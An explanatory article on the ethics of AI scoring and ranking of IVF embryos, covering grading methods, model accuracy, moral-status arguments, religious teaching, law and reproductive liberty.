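# Ethical objections to scoring and ranking IVF embryos with AI

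## How IVF embryos are graded, scored and chosen

In vitro fertilisation (IVF) is a fertility treatment in which laboratory scientists called embryologists fertilise eggs outside the body and grow the embryos for a few days. A doctor then places one embryo, or occasionally two, in the uterus. *Implementation readiness of artificial intelligence in in vitro fertilization* (Chang, 2026) reports more than twelve million IVF births since the first in 1978.

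IVF treatment often produces more embryos than a clinic will transfer at once. Embryologists have traditionally judged by eye which to transfer first, but some clinics now also use artificial intelligence (AI) software that scores embryos from pictures and ranks each patient's embryos by score. Some critics hold that this ranking wrongs the embryos at the bottom of the list, and others that selecting embryos demeans disabled people. Some philosophers think ranking is permissible, and some think parents have a moral reason to do it. The two sides also disagree about what the scores mean.

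### From egg collection to transfer

In an ordinary menstrual cycle, a woman usually releases one egg. IVF begins with a course of hormones that makes several ripen together. A doctor collects them, and an embryologist either mixes them with sperm or injects one sperm into each. The embryos then grow in an incubator for two to six days.

*Ethical Implementation of Artificial Intelligence to Select Embryos in In Vitro Fertilization* (Afnan, Rudin and colleagues, 2021) describes how embryos develop in the lab. Hours after fertilisation, two small bodies appear in the egg, one holding the mother's DNA and the other the father's. The first division produces two cells. From the third day the cells pack together, and by the fourth the borders between them are no longer visible. Over the next day or two a cavity opens and the cells separate into an outer layer, the trophectoderm, which will form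 part of the placenta, and the inner cell mass, which becomes the fetus. The embryo is now a blastocyst, and most scoring happens at this stage. Typically two to four embryos reach it, and the embryologist picks from this cohort.

Clinics make several embryos because most embryos fail. In the United Kingdom, the average birth rate per embryo transferred was 30% in 2024, according to *Fertility treatment 2024* (2026), the yearly statistics from the fertility regulator, the Human Fertilisation and Embryology Authority (HFEA). The rate was 38% for patients aged 18 to 34 and 8% for those aged 43 and 44. These figures cover only embryos already chosen for transfer. If three embryos each had an independent 30% chance, transferring them one after another would give roughly a two-in-three chance of at least one baby.

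Transferring all three together would be quicker, but twins and triplets bring higher risks of preterm birth, pre-eclampsia, stillbirth, and maternal and newborn death. British clinics therefore transferred a single embryo in 84% of cases in 2024. The multiple birth rate fell from 14.4% to 3.2% in the ten years to 2024, while the birth rate per embryo rose.

The embryologist freezes the remaining embryos that look viable, in case the first transfer fails or the parents later want a sibling. Frozen transfers now account for 48% of British IVF cycles. The embryologist therefore decides both the order in which to transfer embryos (ranking) and which ones never to transfer (deselection). A score can influence either decision, but deselection matters much more for the embryo. Afnan and colleagues remark that this kind of competition does not occur in nature.

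### Grading by eye

Most embryologists grade a blastocyst on the Gardner scale. A number from 1 to 6 records expansion, meaning how far the cavity has grown and whether the embryo has begun to hatch from its shell. Two letters from A to C then rate the inner cell mass and the trophectoderm, or outer layer. A 4AB blastocyst has expanded well and has a tightly packed inner cell mass with many cells, but its outer layer is slightly sparse or uneven. The American Society for Reproductive Medicine's *Artificial intelligence in the in vitro fertilization laboratory* (2026) lists two other systems widely used in the United States, Veeck and SART, which rate the same features and translate into Gardner's terms.

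This morphological grade describes how an embryo looks. It is useful because better-looking embryos lead to pregnancy more often, but it depends on who assigns it. Lamm and Allen (2026), in *Artificial intelligence in the IVF Lab*, put agreement between embryologists at only about 60 to 70%. Martel and Franasiak (2026), in *Moving from subjectivity to standardization?*, report lower figures from a double-blind study of embryo images. Embryologists were consistent 52.14% of the time when choosing embryos for biopsy and 57.68% when choosing embryos for freezing. A neural network (software that learns patterns from examples) was consistent 83.92% of the time on both tasks. Consistency doesn't guarantee accuracy, since a program can repeat the same mistake every time. But the human figures mean that the order of a patient's embryos may depend on which embryologist grades them. Maresca, D'Amato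 and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence in Embryo Selection*, note that even senior embryologists can rank the same cohort differently.

### How software arrives at a score

Developers market AI scoring largely as a remedy for this disagreement. One of the best-documented products is iDAScore, from Vitrolife, which also makes incubators with built-in cameras. In *Robust and generalizable embryo selection based on artificial intelligence*, Berntsen, Rimestad and colleagues (2022) describe how they built the first version.

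The developers gathered videos of 115,832 embryos, recorded at 18 clinics between 2011 and 2019. The incubators photographed each embryo every 11 to 15 minutes without anyone having to take it out. The model received 128 frames from each video, one hour apart, covering roughly the period from 12 to 140 hours after insemination. It received no other information, such as the patient's age.

Each embryo then needed a label, the outcome that the model would learn to predict. Clinics had transferred 14,644 of the embryos and knew the results. The developers labelled 4,337 of these as successes, because an ultrasound scan after seven weeks showed a fetal heartbeat for every embryo in the transfer, and 10,307 as failures, because there was no pregnancy or no heartbeat. Embryologists had discarded the other 101,188 embryos, 87% of the total, most for their appearance or development and 1,610 for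 abnormal chromosomes. The developers labelled all of these as failures too.

That choice affects what the score contains, because for most of the embryos in the data the "failure" is an embryologist's decision rather than an observed outcome. Berntsen and colleagues tested the effect by training versions of the model with and without the discarded embryos. All of them did about equally well on transferred embryos. The version that included the discards was better only at sorting the whole collection, that is, at agreeing with embryologists about which embryos to discard.

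The developers trained the software on 98,583 of the embryos. It compared its prediction for each video with the label and adjusted its internal settings to reduce the error, repeating this many thousands of times. The developers then rescaled its output to run from 1.0 to 9.9. The score is relative, so 8.7 does not mean an 87% chance of a heartbeat.

The usual measure of a model's accuracy is the area under the curve, or AUC. It is the probability that the model scores a randomly chosen embryo that led to a heartbeat higher than a randomly chosen one that did not, so 0.5 is no better than chance and 1 is perfect. On embryos not used in its training, iDAScore reached 0.67 among those that clinics had transferred, meaning it ordered about two in three pairs correctly. Over all embryos, including those discarded, it reached 0.95. The higher figure is less useful, because embryologists don't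 need help telling a promising blastocyst from an embryo that stopped growing on day three. Afnan and colleagues relay the same criticism of IVY, an earlier video model with an AUC of 0.93. The AUC of a later iDAScore, which Vitrolife trained on more than 180,000 embryos, ranges from 0.62 for embryos transferred on day two to 0.71 for those transferred on day five, according to *EmbryoProfiler* (2026).

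In daily use, the embryologist sees a score beside each embryo's image. If a patient has four blastocysts scored 8.7, 7.9, 5.2 and 2.8, she would ordinarily transfer the first, freeze the second and third, and consider carefully whether to keep the fourth. She can overrule the ranking. Martel and Franasiak describe a study of 1,321 treatment cycles at one American centre, again with Berntsen as first author, which compared the embryo that staff chose by eye with the one that iDAScore ranked first. The two matched in 58.6% of cases, so following the software would have meant a different first transfer in about four cases out of ten. They matched more often when the embryologist had at least five years' experience, and less often when there were more usable embryos to choose from.

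Other developers use a single still picture, which saves the clinic from buying an expensive camera incubator but loses the record of how the embryo divided. Maresca and colleagues describe Life Whisperer, which sorts still images into viable and non-viable and was right 64.3% of the time in blinded tests. A model by Khosravi and others had a different task, reproducing embryologists' own verdicts of good and poor quality, which it did with 96.94% accuracy. Lamm and Allen point out that if the graders disagree a third of the time, a model of this type learns their disagreement along with their skill.

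### Implantation, chromosomes and genes

All the products above are meant to predict implantation or pregnancy, either directly or through a grade. News coverage tends to confuse them with two other kinds of score, which are based on different evidence and are used to assess different things.

One kind of score estimates whether an embryo has the right number of chromosomes. The wrong number, called aneuploidy, often prevents a birth and sometimes leads to a condition such as Down syndrome. In the established test, an embryologist biopsies a few cells from the trophectoderm and a laboratory counts their chromosomes. Several groups have tried to predict the result from images alone. ASRM reports accuracies of 60 to 75% in the largest study and an AUC of 0.76 for a more recent automated model.

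Implantation scores also partly reflect whether an embryo has normal chromosomes, as expected, since aneuploid embryos often fail. In *Towards Automation in IVF*, a retrospective study of 3,604 blastocysts with known chromosome results, iDAScore had an AUC of 0.66 for live birth and 0.60 for normal chromosomes, although Vitrolife built the model to predict neither. *Deep Learning Models*, a review of six such studies, cites another set of 3,448 blastocysts in which embryos with normal chromosomes had higher average scores. A clinic that ranks embryos only by predicted pregnancy therefore also ranks weakly against aneuploidy, whether or not it intends to.

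Polygenic scoring uses an embryo's DNA rather than its appearance. A laboratory reads the DNA, and a computer adds up the small effects of many genetic variants to estimate the future person's risk of conditions such as heart disease, diabetes or certain cancers. Some companies also score traits linked to intelligence and height. Femtech World, a trade publication, reports that British couples have requested their embryos' raw genetic data and sent it abroad for this scoring because British clinics are not allowed to offer it. Lamm and Allen note that ASRM's committees have concluded that polygenic screening is not ready for routine clinical use.

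### How many clinics use AI scoring

Nobody seems to have a good count of how many IVF professionals use AI to score embryos. Chang cites the usual figures, which come from surveys of IVF professionals and show that 24.8% used AI in 2022 and 53.2% in 2025. Those figures cover any use of AI, including software for hormone doses or ultrasound scans, so the share who score embryos with it must be lower, perhaps much lower. In June 2026, Maresca and colleagues still described grading by eye as the main method in many laboratories.

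In September 2025 the US Food and Drug Administration cleared Fairtility's CHLOE Blast, the first IVF tool of its kind to receive FDA clearance. According to Chang, iDAScore has the European CE mark but no US clearance.

Clinics' use of AI also depends on who pays for treatment. *AI Embryo Selection Keeps Failing Its Trials. British Clinics Sell It Anyway* (King's Global Affairs, 2026) summarises a comparison of British and Dutch clinics by Esca van Blarikom and Manuela Perrotta. Dutch insurance covers the first three cycles, clinics may not charge patients for unproven extras, and most clinics treat AI with caution. In Britain, patients pay for about three-quarters of cycles themselves, and one group charges £995 a cycle for its own AI tool, though randomised trials have not shown that such tools do better than embryologists.

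### Three ways to value an embryo

Embryologists often call an embryo "good", "top-quality" or "the best in the dish", and in the laboratory these words nearly always refer to its chance of becoming a baby. People outside the laboratory understand them differently, and much of the dispute over ranking arises because one embryo can be "better" than another in three separate ways.

One embryo can be more valuable than another in the sense that it is more likely to become a baby. This is a prediction about a biological process, and it can turn out to be wrong. iDAScore estimates this likelihood only indirectly, because it was trained to predict a heartbeat at seven weeks, and some pregnancies end after that.

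An embryo can be called better because it is likely to become a person whose life goes better. Polygenic scores for disease, if they work, are relevant to this judgment. Two blastocysts might have the same chance of birth while one carries a higher risk of diabetes. Calling the other one better is a claim about a future life, and it depends on a view of what makes a life go well, which can't be read from an image or a DNA sequence. Chromosome results can concern either the chance of birth or the life that follows. For most aneuploidies the question is whether a child will be born at all, but with Down syndrome a child may well be born, and the argument is then about that child's life.

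An embryo can also have greater moral status, meaning that it matters more for its own sake and others owe it more. No developer has trained a model to predict moral status, and it is hard to imagine what the labels would be. Loose wording still makes it easy to confuse moral status, predicted traits and the chance of implantation. Scientific American's *Can AI help improve the chances of a successful IVF pregnancy?* moves within a few paragraphs between using AI to screen for height or eye colour and using it to judge which embryo is most likely to implant.

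Someone who believes that every embryo has the full moral status of a person must think that two embryos from the same cohort, one scored 8.7 and the other 2.8, have equal moral status. So must someone who believes that no five-day embryo has any moral status. Neither can read the scores as a ranking of moral worth. The question is harder for someone who grounds moral status in an embryo's potential to develop into a person. On that view, an embryo that cannot develop at all might have less of a claim than one that can, and a low score, if it were reliable enough, would be some evidence that an embryo cannot develop.

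## The objection that ranking wrongs the embryo

If a five-day embryo has the same moral status as a newborn, a clinic wrongs the embryos it passes over when it scores four of them from photographs and lets the scores decide which one gets a chance to live. No decent hospital would choose among four newborns this way. The objection depends on the claim about moral status, which some people defend without appealing to religion.

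### The argument that each of us was once an embryo

Probably the fullest secular defence is *Embryo: A Defense of Human Life* (2008), by Robert George, a legal philosopher at Princeton, and Christopher Tollefsen, a philosopher at the University of South Carolina. They begin with a boy named Noah. In September 2005, after Hurricane Katrina, police officers in boats rescued about 1,400 frozen embryos from a flooded New Orleans hospital, and sixteen months later Noah was born from one of them. George and Tollefsen argue that the officers saved Noah himself, at a very early age, rather than material from which a doctor later made him.

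George and Tollefsen argue from biology that an embryo is a whole human organism at an early stage of life, as a toddler is at a later one. A sperm and an egg are parts of the parents' bodies, and neither will develop much further alone. A skin cell contains human DNA, but it too works as part of a larger body. When a sperm and an egg fuse, they produce an embryo that is genetically distinct from both parents and directs its own growth towards an adult human body, needing only nutrition and a suitable environment.

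They then claim that you are a human organism, not a mind that inhabits one. If so, you began when the organism began, and everything since has been the growth of a single being. The moral theologian Charles Camosy writes in an essay for UnHerd that "all of us were once an embryo". A philosopher who thinks that a person is essentially a stream of consciousness will disagree, because on that theory the person begins some months after the embryo does.

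The remaining premise is moral. People who deny that embryos have full moral status usually point to something embryos lack, such as consciousness or the ability to reason. George and Tollefsen reply that newborns cannot reason either. They add that some adults reason better than others, so if worth depended on a developed ability, people would not have equal worth. They hold that human beings have worth because of the kind of being they are, and that a human organism has the basic capacity for thought from the start, although its brain takes years to develop enough to use it. They conclude that an embryo has the same right as anyone else not to be killed.

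Critics mostly attack this moral premise. Michael Sandel, a political philosopher at Harvard, pointed out in "Embryo Ethics" (2004) that every oak was once an acorn, yet nobody mourns an acorn eaten by a squirrel as they would mourn an oak that falls in a storm. By this argument, something can gain value as it grows, even if it grows by continuous steps. George and the philosopher Patrick Lee answered that we value oaks for their size and grandeur, which acorns and saplings both lack. If we valued humans in the same way, killing an infant would matter as little as killing a sapling.

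That reply works against anyone who bases moral status on reasoning or self-awareness, but less well against someone who bases it on sentience, the ability to feel. A newborn can feel pain, while a blastocyst has no nerve cells, so a sentience standard protects the infant but not the embryo. But a mouse is sentient too, so defenders of this standard need a further reason to treat a baby better than a mouse. The underlying dispute is whether people matter for what they are or for what they can feel and do, which embryology can't settle.

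### Twinning and potential

An embryo can split into identical twins until about two weeks after fertilisation, and this happens in roughly one pregnancy in 250. Norman Ford, a Catholic priest and philosopher, argued in *When Did I Begin?* (1988) that an embryo that might still become two people is not yet one individual. If an embryo splits into twins, Ann and Beth, it cannot have been both of them, because they are two people, and there seems no reason to say that it was one rather than the other.

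George and Tollefsen compare the embryo with a flatworm. If someone cuts a flatworm in half, each half can grow into a whole worm, but nobody infers that there was no worm before the cut. They seem right that a single organism can be divisible. But twinning does count against the slogan that all of us were once a fertilised egg, since identical twins may each have begun at the split. Embryologists score embryos well within the two weeks when twinning can occur, but the possibility of twinning does not show that an embryo has no moral status before it splits.

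Others argue that the embryo deserves protection because it will become a person. The philosopher Joel Feinberg gave the standard objection, that a potential president of the United States has no authority over the army. An IVF embryo also cannot become a person unless a doctor transfers it. And the argument would mean that an embryo's claim to protection weakens as its score falls, which few defenders of embryos would accept.

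George and Tollefsen avoid this result because the capacity they care about belongs equally to every human organism. For them a low score is a prognosis, and a sick infant with a poor prognosis is worth no less than a healthy one. They can still accept that some embryos are already dead. In 2004 the physicians Donald Landry and Howard Zucker proposed that an embryo dies when its cells irreversibly stop dividing. Discarding such an embryo wrongs nobody, even on the strictest view. A low score is much weaker evidence of death than irreversible arrest is, because the software often ranks two embryos in the wrong order.

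### Natural loss

Many embryos die in the first weeks after ordinary conception, usually before the woman knows that she is pregnant. In "The Scourge" (2008), the Oxford philosopher Toby Ord estimated that a mother of three has typically lost about five other embryos. If each was a person, natural embryo loss kills more than half of all people and is a far worse problem than cancer. Yet hardly anyone, including people who campaign against IVF, demands a huge medical effort to prevent it. Ord concluded that those who claim full moral status for embryos must either support such an effort or give up the claim.

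Estimates of embryo loss are uncertain. The physiologist Gavin Jarvis estimated in a 2016 review that 40 to 60% of embryos in healthy women are lost between fertilisation and birth. Pelliccioni (2026), in *Against Designer-ish Babies*, written for the anti-abortion group Rehumanize International, cites an estimate that 26% of pregnancies end in miscarriage, which leaves out embryos that die before they implant. Even the lowest of these rates would make embryo loss one of the most common causes of human death.

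Pelliccioni replies that killing an embryo on purpose differs from accepting a natural death. This is a good answer to anyone who says that clinics may discard embryos because nature does, but Ord asks why people who believe that embryos are persons do so little to save them. A better reply to Ord is that inconsistent behaviour doesn't make a belief false. For most of history nearly half of all children died before adulthood and most parents could do nothing about it, but the children mattered no less. Many of the embryos that die naturally also have chromosome errors that no doctor could repair.

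Ord's argument therefore suggests that few people believe in full moral status in the form they state it, but it doesn't refute the belief itself. Koplin, Johnston and colleagues (2024) use the argument in this more modest way in *Ethics of artificial intelligence in embryo assessment*. They observe that even opponents of abortion seldom regard a miscarriage in the early weeks as a tragedy on the scale of an adult's death.

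### Does the argument condemn ranking, or only discarding?

Even if every embryo has full moral status, ranking embryos isn't necessarily wrong. When an intensive care unit has one bed and three patients, the staff may rank the patients by their chance of survival and give the bed to the one most likely to live, without judging the other two less valuable as people. A couple could similarly transfer the embryo with the best chance first and commit to transferring each of the others later.

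Few couples make that promise, and in IVF the clinic also creates the shortage by fertilising more eggs than the patient is likely to need, whereas the intensive care doctors didn't cause the three illnesses. If the first transfer produces a baby and the parents want no more children, the clinic may never transfer the lower-ranked embryos. Someone who accepts George and Tollefsen's argument should therefore object mainly to making surplus embryos and to abandoning or destroying them. Ranking is part of the wrong because it determines which embryos are left over.

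Some people in fertility medicine also object to discarding embryos rather than to ranking them, but for a different reason. *Novel embryo selection strategies* argues that the main danger of new tools is their use to deselect and discard embryos, because patients may lose some that would have given them a child.

### Catholic teaching on IVF and on AI

The Catholic Church has the most developed official position against embryo selection. The Vatican's doctrinal office, the Congregation for the Doctrine of the Faith, set it out in 1987 in its *Instruction on Respect for Human Life in its Origin*, known as *Donum Vitae*. The Congregation gave the words "zygote", "pre-embryo", "embryo" and "foetus" an "identical ethical relevance" and wrote that from the moment the zygote forms, the new being "demands the unconditional respect that is morally due to the human being". It repeated that sentence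 in 2008 in *Dignitas Personae*, which responded to newer techniques.

Catholic teaching contains two objections to IVF. One is that it takes conception out of the sexual act of a married couple, so it would be wrong even if every embryo survived. The other is that clinics freeze, select and destroy embryos. Secular people can share the second objection without the first. The Diocese of Arlington's *The Christian Family, In Vitro Fertilization, and Heroic Witness to True Love* describes the destruction of embryos as a moral difficulty that human reason can recognise on its own.

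*Dignitas Personae* also has a passage on genetic testing of embryos, quoted in Saint Joseph's University's *Does Preimplantation Genetic Diagnosis violate the Catholic Church's teaching*, that applies closely to image scoring. The Congregation contrasts embryo testing, where elimination immediately follows diagnosis, with tests during pregnancy, which leave a couple time to accept a child with a medical problem. It condemns this "qualitative selection" whether the parents want a healthy child, a particular sex or some other quality, and equates destroying the rejected embryos with abortion. A clinic that discards an embryo for a low implantation score does much the same thing, although it relies on a video rather than a biopsy.

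Vatican statements on AI have mostly concerned matters other than ranking embryos. *Antiqua et nova*, a note that two Vatican departments issued in January 2025, warns against valuing people for the work they can do. In 2024, speaking about autonomous weapons, Pope Francis said that no machine should ever choose to take a human life. His successor, Leo XIV, devoted his first encyclical, *Magnifica Humanitas* (2026), to AI. In the National Catholic Bioethics Center's *Bioethical Insights in Magnifica Humanitas*, Joseph Meaney focuses on the encyclical's treatment of transhumanism, education and monopoly power.

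Leo came closer to addressing embryo scoring on 22 June 2026, in a speech recorded in the Holy See Press Office's *Audience with the members of the "Fondation Jérôme Lejeune"*. The foundation is named after the geneticist who found the extra chromosome that causes Down syndrome and then campaigned against using the discovery to prevent births. Leo said that no physician should be allowed to decide the life of an embryo or an elderly person "on the basis of laboratory algorithms", because a person's value does not depend on what he or she accomplishes or produces. He did not mention scoring software, and since he also spoke of the elderly, he may have meant any rule that sorts patients by usefulness. The principle would cover a clinic that discards embryos by score. Catholic World Report's *Pope Leo XIV backs pro-life alternative to IVF* reported on 1 December 2026 that he supported NaPro,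 a form of fertility treatment in which doctors chart the woman's cycle and treat the underlying causes of infertility.

The most detailed Catholic treatment of AI scoring comes from Mateusz Dańczak, of the theology faculty at Adam Mickiewicz University in Poznań. In *Artificial Intelligence in In Vitro Fertilization* (2025), Dańczak accepts that the software may work. He describes a model called DeepEmbryo, which predicted pregnancy correctly for 75% of embryos in its test set, while five experienced embryologists given the same images were right between 39.68% and 60.32% of the time. All the images came from one Iranian centre. He argues that the model's accuracy makes no moral difference. Secular critics want developers to build models that doctors can understand and to remove bias from them. Dańczak thinks scoring would be impermissible even if developers made both changes, because it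 would still serve a practice that violates human dignity.

He also believes that AI brings dangers of its own, including blurred responsibility and a kind of "deification", in which people give a machine the power over life and death that belongs to God. This is compatible with his main conclusion, because if IVF is always wrong, better software cannot make it right, but careless use of software could make it worse. His central argument, however, applies equally to an embryologist with a microscope, so it gives a couple who already accept IVF no particular reason to refuse the software.

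Other religious authorities disagree about the embryo. In June 2024 the Southern Baptist Convention, the largest Protestant denomination in the United States, passed a resolution close to the Catholic view on embryos' right to life, although it did not condemn all IVF. Jewish law gives the early embryo much less standing. A passage in the Talmud calls it "mere water" for the first forty days, and many rabbis permit IVF, genetic testing and the discarding of embryos that will not be used. Many Muslim scholars hold that the soul enters the fetus at 120 days, and others at 40. Muslim scholars commonly allow IVF for a married couple using their own eggs and sperm. In 1990 the International Islamic Fiqh Academy, a body of jurists from many Muslim countries, advised doctors to fertilise only as many eggs as they would transfer, and to leave any surplus embryos without medical care until they died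 naturally.

### The charge that scoring turns embryos into products

A second Catholic objection concerns the attitude behind scoring. *Dignitas Personae*, quoted in *Despite Appearances, IVF is NOT Pro Life* (2024), complains that IVF treats the embryo as "a mass of cells to be used, selected and discarded". In *Embryo Selection in the Context of In Vitro Fertilization*, Pugeda (2023) applies this complaint to software, arguing that selection already treats embryos as commodities and that AI deepens the disrespect by placing them under what Pope Francis called the "technocratic paradigm", which Meaney describes as a logic of efficiency, control and profit. Aufieri and Mastrocola (2025), who reviewed the ethical literature on AI embryo selection in *Balancing Technology, Ethics, and Society*, explain that this paradigm might lead clinic staff to trust data over moral judgment and to treat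 every problem as one of optimisation.

Camosy makes the objection more harshly. *Thousands more embryos could perish due to AI use in IVF* (Catholic Herald, 2026) reports his view that the fertility industry offers "optimisation and quality control" for a product bought like any other. He expects the problem to get worse when scientists can turn ordinary body cells into eggs, because a single round of IVF might then produce 15,000 embryos for software to sort.

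Camosy's examples are the companies Orchid and Nucleus, which sell genetic predictions about the future child. Nucleus lets customers choose by height, eye colour and intelligence. The comparison with shopping is fair there, because customers compare the features of possible children. An implantation score gives no information about those features. A couple who would welcome any child, and who use the score to find the embryo most likely to become one, aren't choosing between features.

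Even so, the couple do treat their embryos as replaceable. If the first transfer fails, they move to the next embryo, which is not how people treat children. Whether that is wrong depends on the embryo's moral status. People generally don't think it disrespectful to treat eggs or sperm as replaceable, and someone who thinks a blastocyst has the same status won't object here either. The charge that clinics treat embryos as products forcefully describes the wrong for people who already accept that embryos are persons, but it gives others little reason to agree.

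Koplin and colleagues at Monash University examined the related worry that AI dehumanises reproduction. People often fear that a computer will reduce them to data and overlook what is particular about them. The group first argue that embryo scoring cannot do this to patients, because the software assesses only their embryos. They also rule out the embryos, which lack the capacities that in their view entitle a being to that kind of respect, such as rational thought, self-consciousness or sentience.

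They then suppose, for the sake of argument, that embryos deserve some respect for their symbolic value. They argue that even then, software shows an embryo no less respect than an embryologist does, because both judge it by its looks. Making a major decision about a person based on looks would be insulting, but they consider judging by looks unavoidable in embryo selection.

An embryologist's Gardner grade of 4AB is as much a judgment of appearance as an AI score of 7.9, which is a strong answer to Pugeda's claim that AI deepens the disrespect to the embryo. If AI does add disrespect, the cause must be something other than the basis of the judgment, such as delegating the decision to a machine. The comparison doesn't answer people who think the embryologist also does wrong, as most Catholic critics do.

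Clinics could avoid judging embryos by appearance if they fertilised one egg at a time or transferred embryos in an order drawn by lot, though patients would probably go through more treatment before having a baby. Clinics choose to judge by appearance because they put the patient's interest in a quick pregnancy above any claim an embryo might have to equal treatment. That priority is reasonable if embryos are not persons.

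### Respect without personhood

Many people believe that an embryo is less than a person but more than a piece of tissue. The British government's inquiry into fertility treatment, chaired by the philosopher Mary Warnock, gave this view its most influential form in 1984. Her committee declined to say when a person begins and instead asked how people ought to treat an embryo. It concluded that the law should give the human embryo some protection. It recommended that nobody be able to own an embryo, and that scientists work on embryos only under licence and for no more than fourteen days, around the time when a line of cells called the primitive streak appears and an embryo can normally no longer split into twins. A large minority of members objected to letting scientists create embryos solely for research.

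Sandel reached a similar position for a different reason. He argued that we can owe respect to things that have no rights, so not everything is either a person or a mere thing. For example, a person who carves initials in an ancient sequoia for fun shows a lack of respect, while someone who uses the forest for a serious purpose need not. He accepted regulated research that destroys blastocysts in the search for cures.

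In "The Puzzle of Profound Respect" (1995), the bioethicist Daniel Callahan questioned what this kind of respect means if it never prevents anyone from doing anything. A panel advising the US National Institutes of Health had said that embryos deserve serious moral consideration, then approved research that destroyed them. The philosopher Bonnie Steinbock compares respect for embryos with respect for the dead. Medical students may dissect a donated body but may not play games with it, although the dead person feels nothing in either case. Respect of this kind requires a good enough reason and rules out trivial or careless uses.

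Applied to embryo scoring, this standard permits transferring embryos in order of their predicted chance of pregnancy, since the clinic made them for pregnancy and somebody has to choose an order. It doesn't clearly permit discarding a viable embryo because of an unproven score. Aufieri and Mastrocola find the same division in the literature, where some authors accept putting the most viable embryos first but reject discarding any embryo solely on the basis of unproven AI. In the earlier example of four blastocysts, respect would require a better reason than its score for discarding the one scored 2.8. The clinic could freeze it, or at least have an embryologist examine it and ask the parents what they want.

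Respect for embryos is less relevant to polygenic scores for height or intelligence. In *The Case Against Perfection* (2007), Sandel objected to choosing such traits because he thought parents should receive children as gifts rather than as projects. Parents who could choose these traits by selecting sperm would have the same attitude, though no embryo would exist to be wronged.

Respect for the embryo usually requires the same thing of a clinic as its duty to patients not to waste embryos that could give them a child, so a sceptic might say that such respect adds nothing in these cases. The duties differ when patients ask a clinic to destroy healthy embryos for a slight reason, such as a predicted height difference of a centimetre or two. A clinic that considered only its patients' wishes would agree, but one that took Warnock's or Sandel's view would have a reason to hesitate, though not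 necessarily an overriding one.

### Laws that protect embryos

Some legal systems give embryos much stronger protection than Warnock's committee proposed. Germany's Embryo Protection Act of 1990 makes it a crime to fertilise more eggs than a doctor will transfer in one cycle, or to transfer more than three embryos at a time. Some clinics read the limit loosely to allow for eggs that will fail, and many freeze fertilised eggs just before the parents' DNA combines, because the Act protects embryos only from that point. German embryologists therefore tend to have fewer embryos to rank. In Alabama, the state's Supreme Court ruled in February 2024 that parents could sue for the wrongful death of a child after a hospital patient wandered into a storage room and dropped several frozen embryos. Some clinics in the state stopped IVF within days. Less than three weeks after the ruling, legislators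 gave clinics and patients immunity from lawsuits and prosecution over embryos that die or are damaged in IVF. The new law protects a clinic that discards an embryo for a low score, but it does not address whether an embryo is a child, so the court's reading of the wrongful-death statute stands.

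## The case that ranking is permissible, or even a duty

The simplest defence of ranking is that the clinic has to choose an embryo anyway, so it may as well choose the one most likely to become a baby. If a patient has four blastocysts and her doctor will transfer one, an embryologist who declines to compare them must still pick one, and the other three miss that transfer just as they would after a careful ranking.

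A lottery would treat the four embryos more equally, but it would tend to lengthen the patient's treatment. If one embryo has a 40% chance of birth and another has 20%, a patient who is willing to transfer both has a 52% chance of a baby whichever goes first. But the first transfer fails 60% of the time if she starts with the better embryo and 80% of the time if she starts with the worse one. Each failure means more medication, another wait and often grief. Koplin and colleagues put the cost of an American IVF cycle at about $8,000 to $15,000, and they think there are moral as well as clinical reasons to shorten the time to pregnancy.

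If five-day embryos are not persons, the clinic does not wrong them by ranking them. Koplin and colleagues describe the decision as one about creating a life, not about the death of someone who already exists. They also reject the charge that scoring dehumanises embryos. If embryos are persons, the clinic may still rank them, by analogy with patients who need the same intensive care bed.

This defence covers the order of transfer. It doesn't show that a clinic may throw away an embryo with a low score, and it supports buying software only if the software predicts better than an embryologist. Koplin and colleagues assume that the tools work. They say that selling them to patients without a real benefit would be premature and arguably exploitative.

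### Reproductive liberty

Other defenders appeal to patients' right to choose, whether or not they choose well. The American legal scholar John Robertson developed this argument in *Children of Choice* (1994). He called the right procreative liberty and defined it as "the freedom to either have children, or to avoid having them", as quoted in *Pushing the boundaries*, an article on womb transplants. Robertson thought that having children matters so much to people's identity and sense of meaning that others may restrict it only to prevent substantial harm. The British philosopher John Harris added that in a democracy the burden of proof falls on whoever wants the restriction. *Reconceiving Reproduction* quotes his threshold, a "high probability of major harm to potential children".

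Ranking by predicted implantation falls far short of that threshold. It also serves the least disputed part of reproductive liberty. *From Public Eugenics to Private Eugenics* points out that reproductive rights let people decide whether to have children and how many, and that the current dispute is about whether they may also decide what kind. A couple using an implantation score are trying to have a child at all, whereas a couple selecting for height are relying on the disputed right to choose what kind of child to have.

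The same liberty entitles a patient to ignore the ranking. If she wants the embryo scored 2.8 transferred first because she means to give every embryo a chance, the clinic should explain the possible downsides of the delay and then do as she asks, unless it has a serious reason to refuse.

Few patients choose so actively. *Ethical and social implications of implementing polygenic embryo screening into clinical care* (Cohn, Barlevy and Lázaro-Muñoz, 2026) reviews 54 articles. In one study it covers, Belgian patients strongly agreed that they would leave selection by polygenic score to professionals, partly to spare themselves hard choices. Another article mentions a few prospective parents who received scores for many diseases and then transferred no embryo.

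A patient can exercise her liberty by handing over a decision, but only if she knows what she is handing over. Afnan and colleagues point out that male and female embryos seem to develop at slightly different speeds, so a model might favour one sex without anyone noticing, even when the patient wanted to leave her child's sex to chance. *Non-invasive prenatal testing for ‘non-medical’ traits* relays a similar concern about tests in pregnancy, that misinformation about results and an exaggerated belief in the power of genes threaten reproductive liberty. A patient who reads an embryo score of 8.7 as an 87% chance of a baby is misinformed in much the same way.

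Robertson argues that patients may choose among embryos, but he gives them no reason to prefer one to another. Some people worry that such a reason would turn into pressure. *Polygenic risk scoring of human embryos*, a study of media coverage, found that some writers expected DNA scores to increase reproductive liberty, while others feared the scores would reduce it because choosing the best embryo might become a parent's moral duty.

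### Savulescu's principle

The Australian philosopher Julian Savulescu argued in 2001 for something close to a duty to rank embryos. In "Procreative Beneficence: Why We Should Select the Best Children", he wrote that couples "should select the child, of the possible children they could have", whose life they can expect, on the available information, to go at least as well as any other's. He called this the principle of procreative beneficence and applied it to single parents too.

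Savulescu argues mainly from an example. A couple have two embryos from IVF, and genetic tests find nothing of note except that one has a predisposition to asthma. Asthma makes life somewhat worse and occasionally kills. Savulescu argues that the couple should transfer the other embryo, because they know of one reason against the first and none in its favour. He compares them to a player in a game of chance who must choose between two prizes of unknown size, one of which carries a small risk of a deduction. The player knows hardly anything about either prize but still has a reason to choose the one without that risk.

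Because the example rests on the effect on the child's life, Savulescu did not limit his argument to disease. He argued that parents should also consider genes that affect how well a life goes in other ways, including any that influence intelligence, even if selecting for them increased social inequality. But he meant "should" in the sense that smokers should give up smoking. He thought other people may try to persuade parents but not force them.

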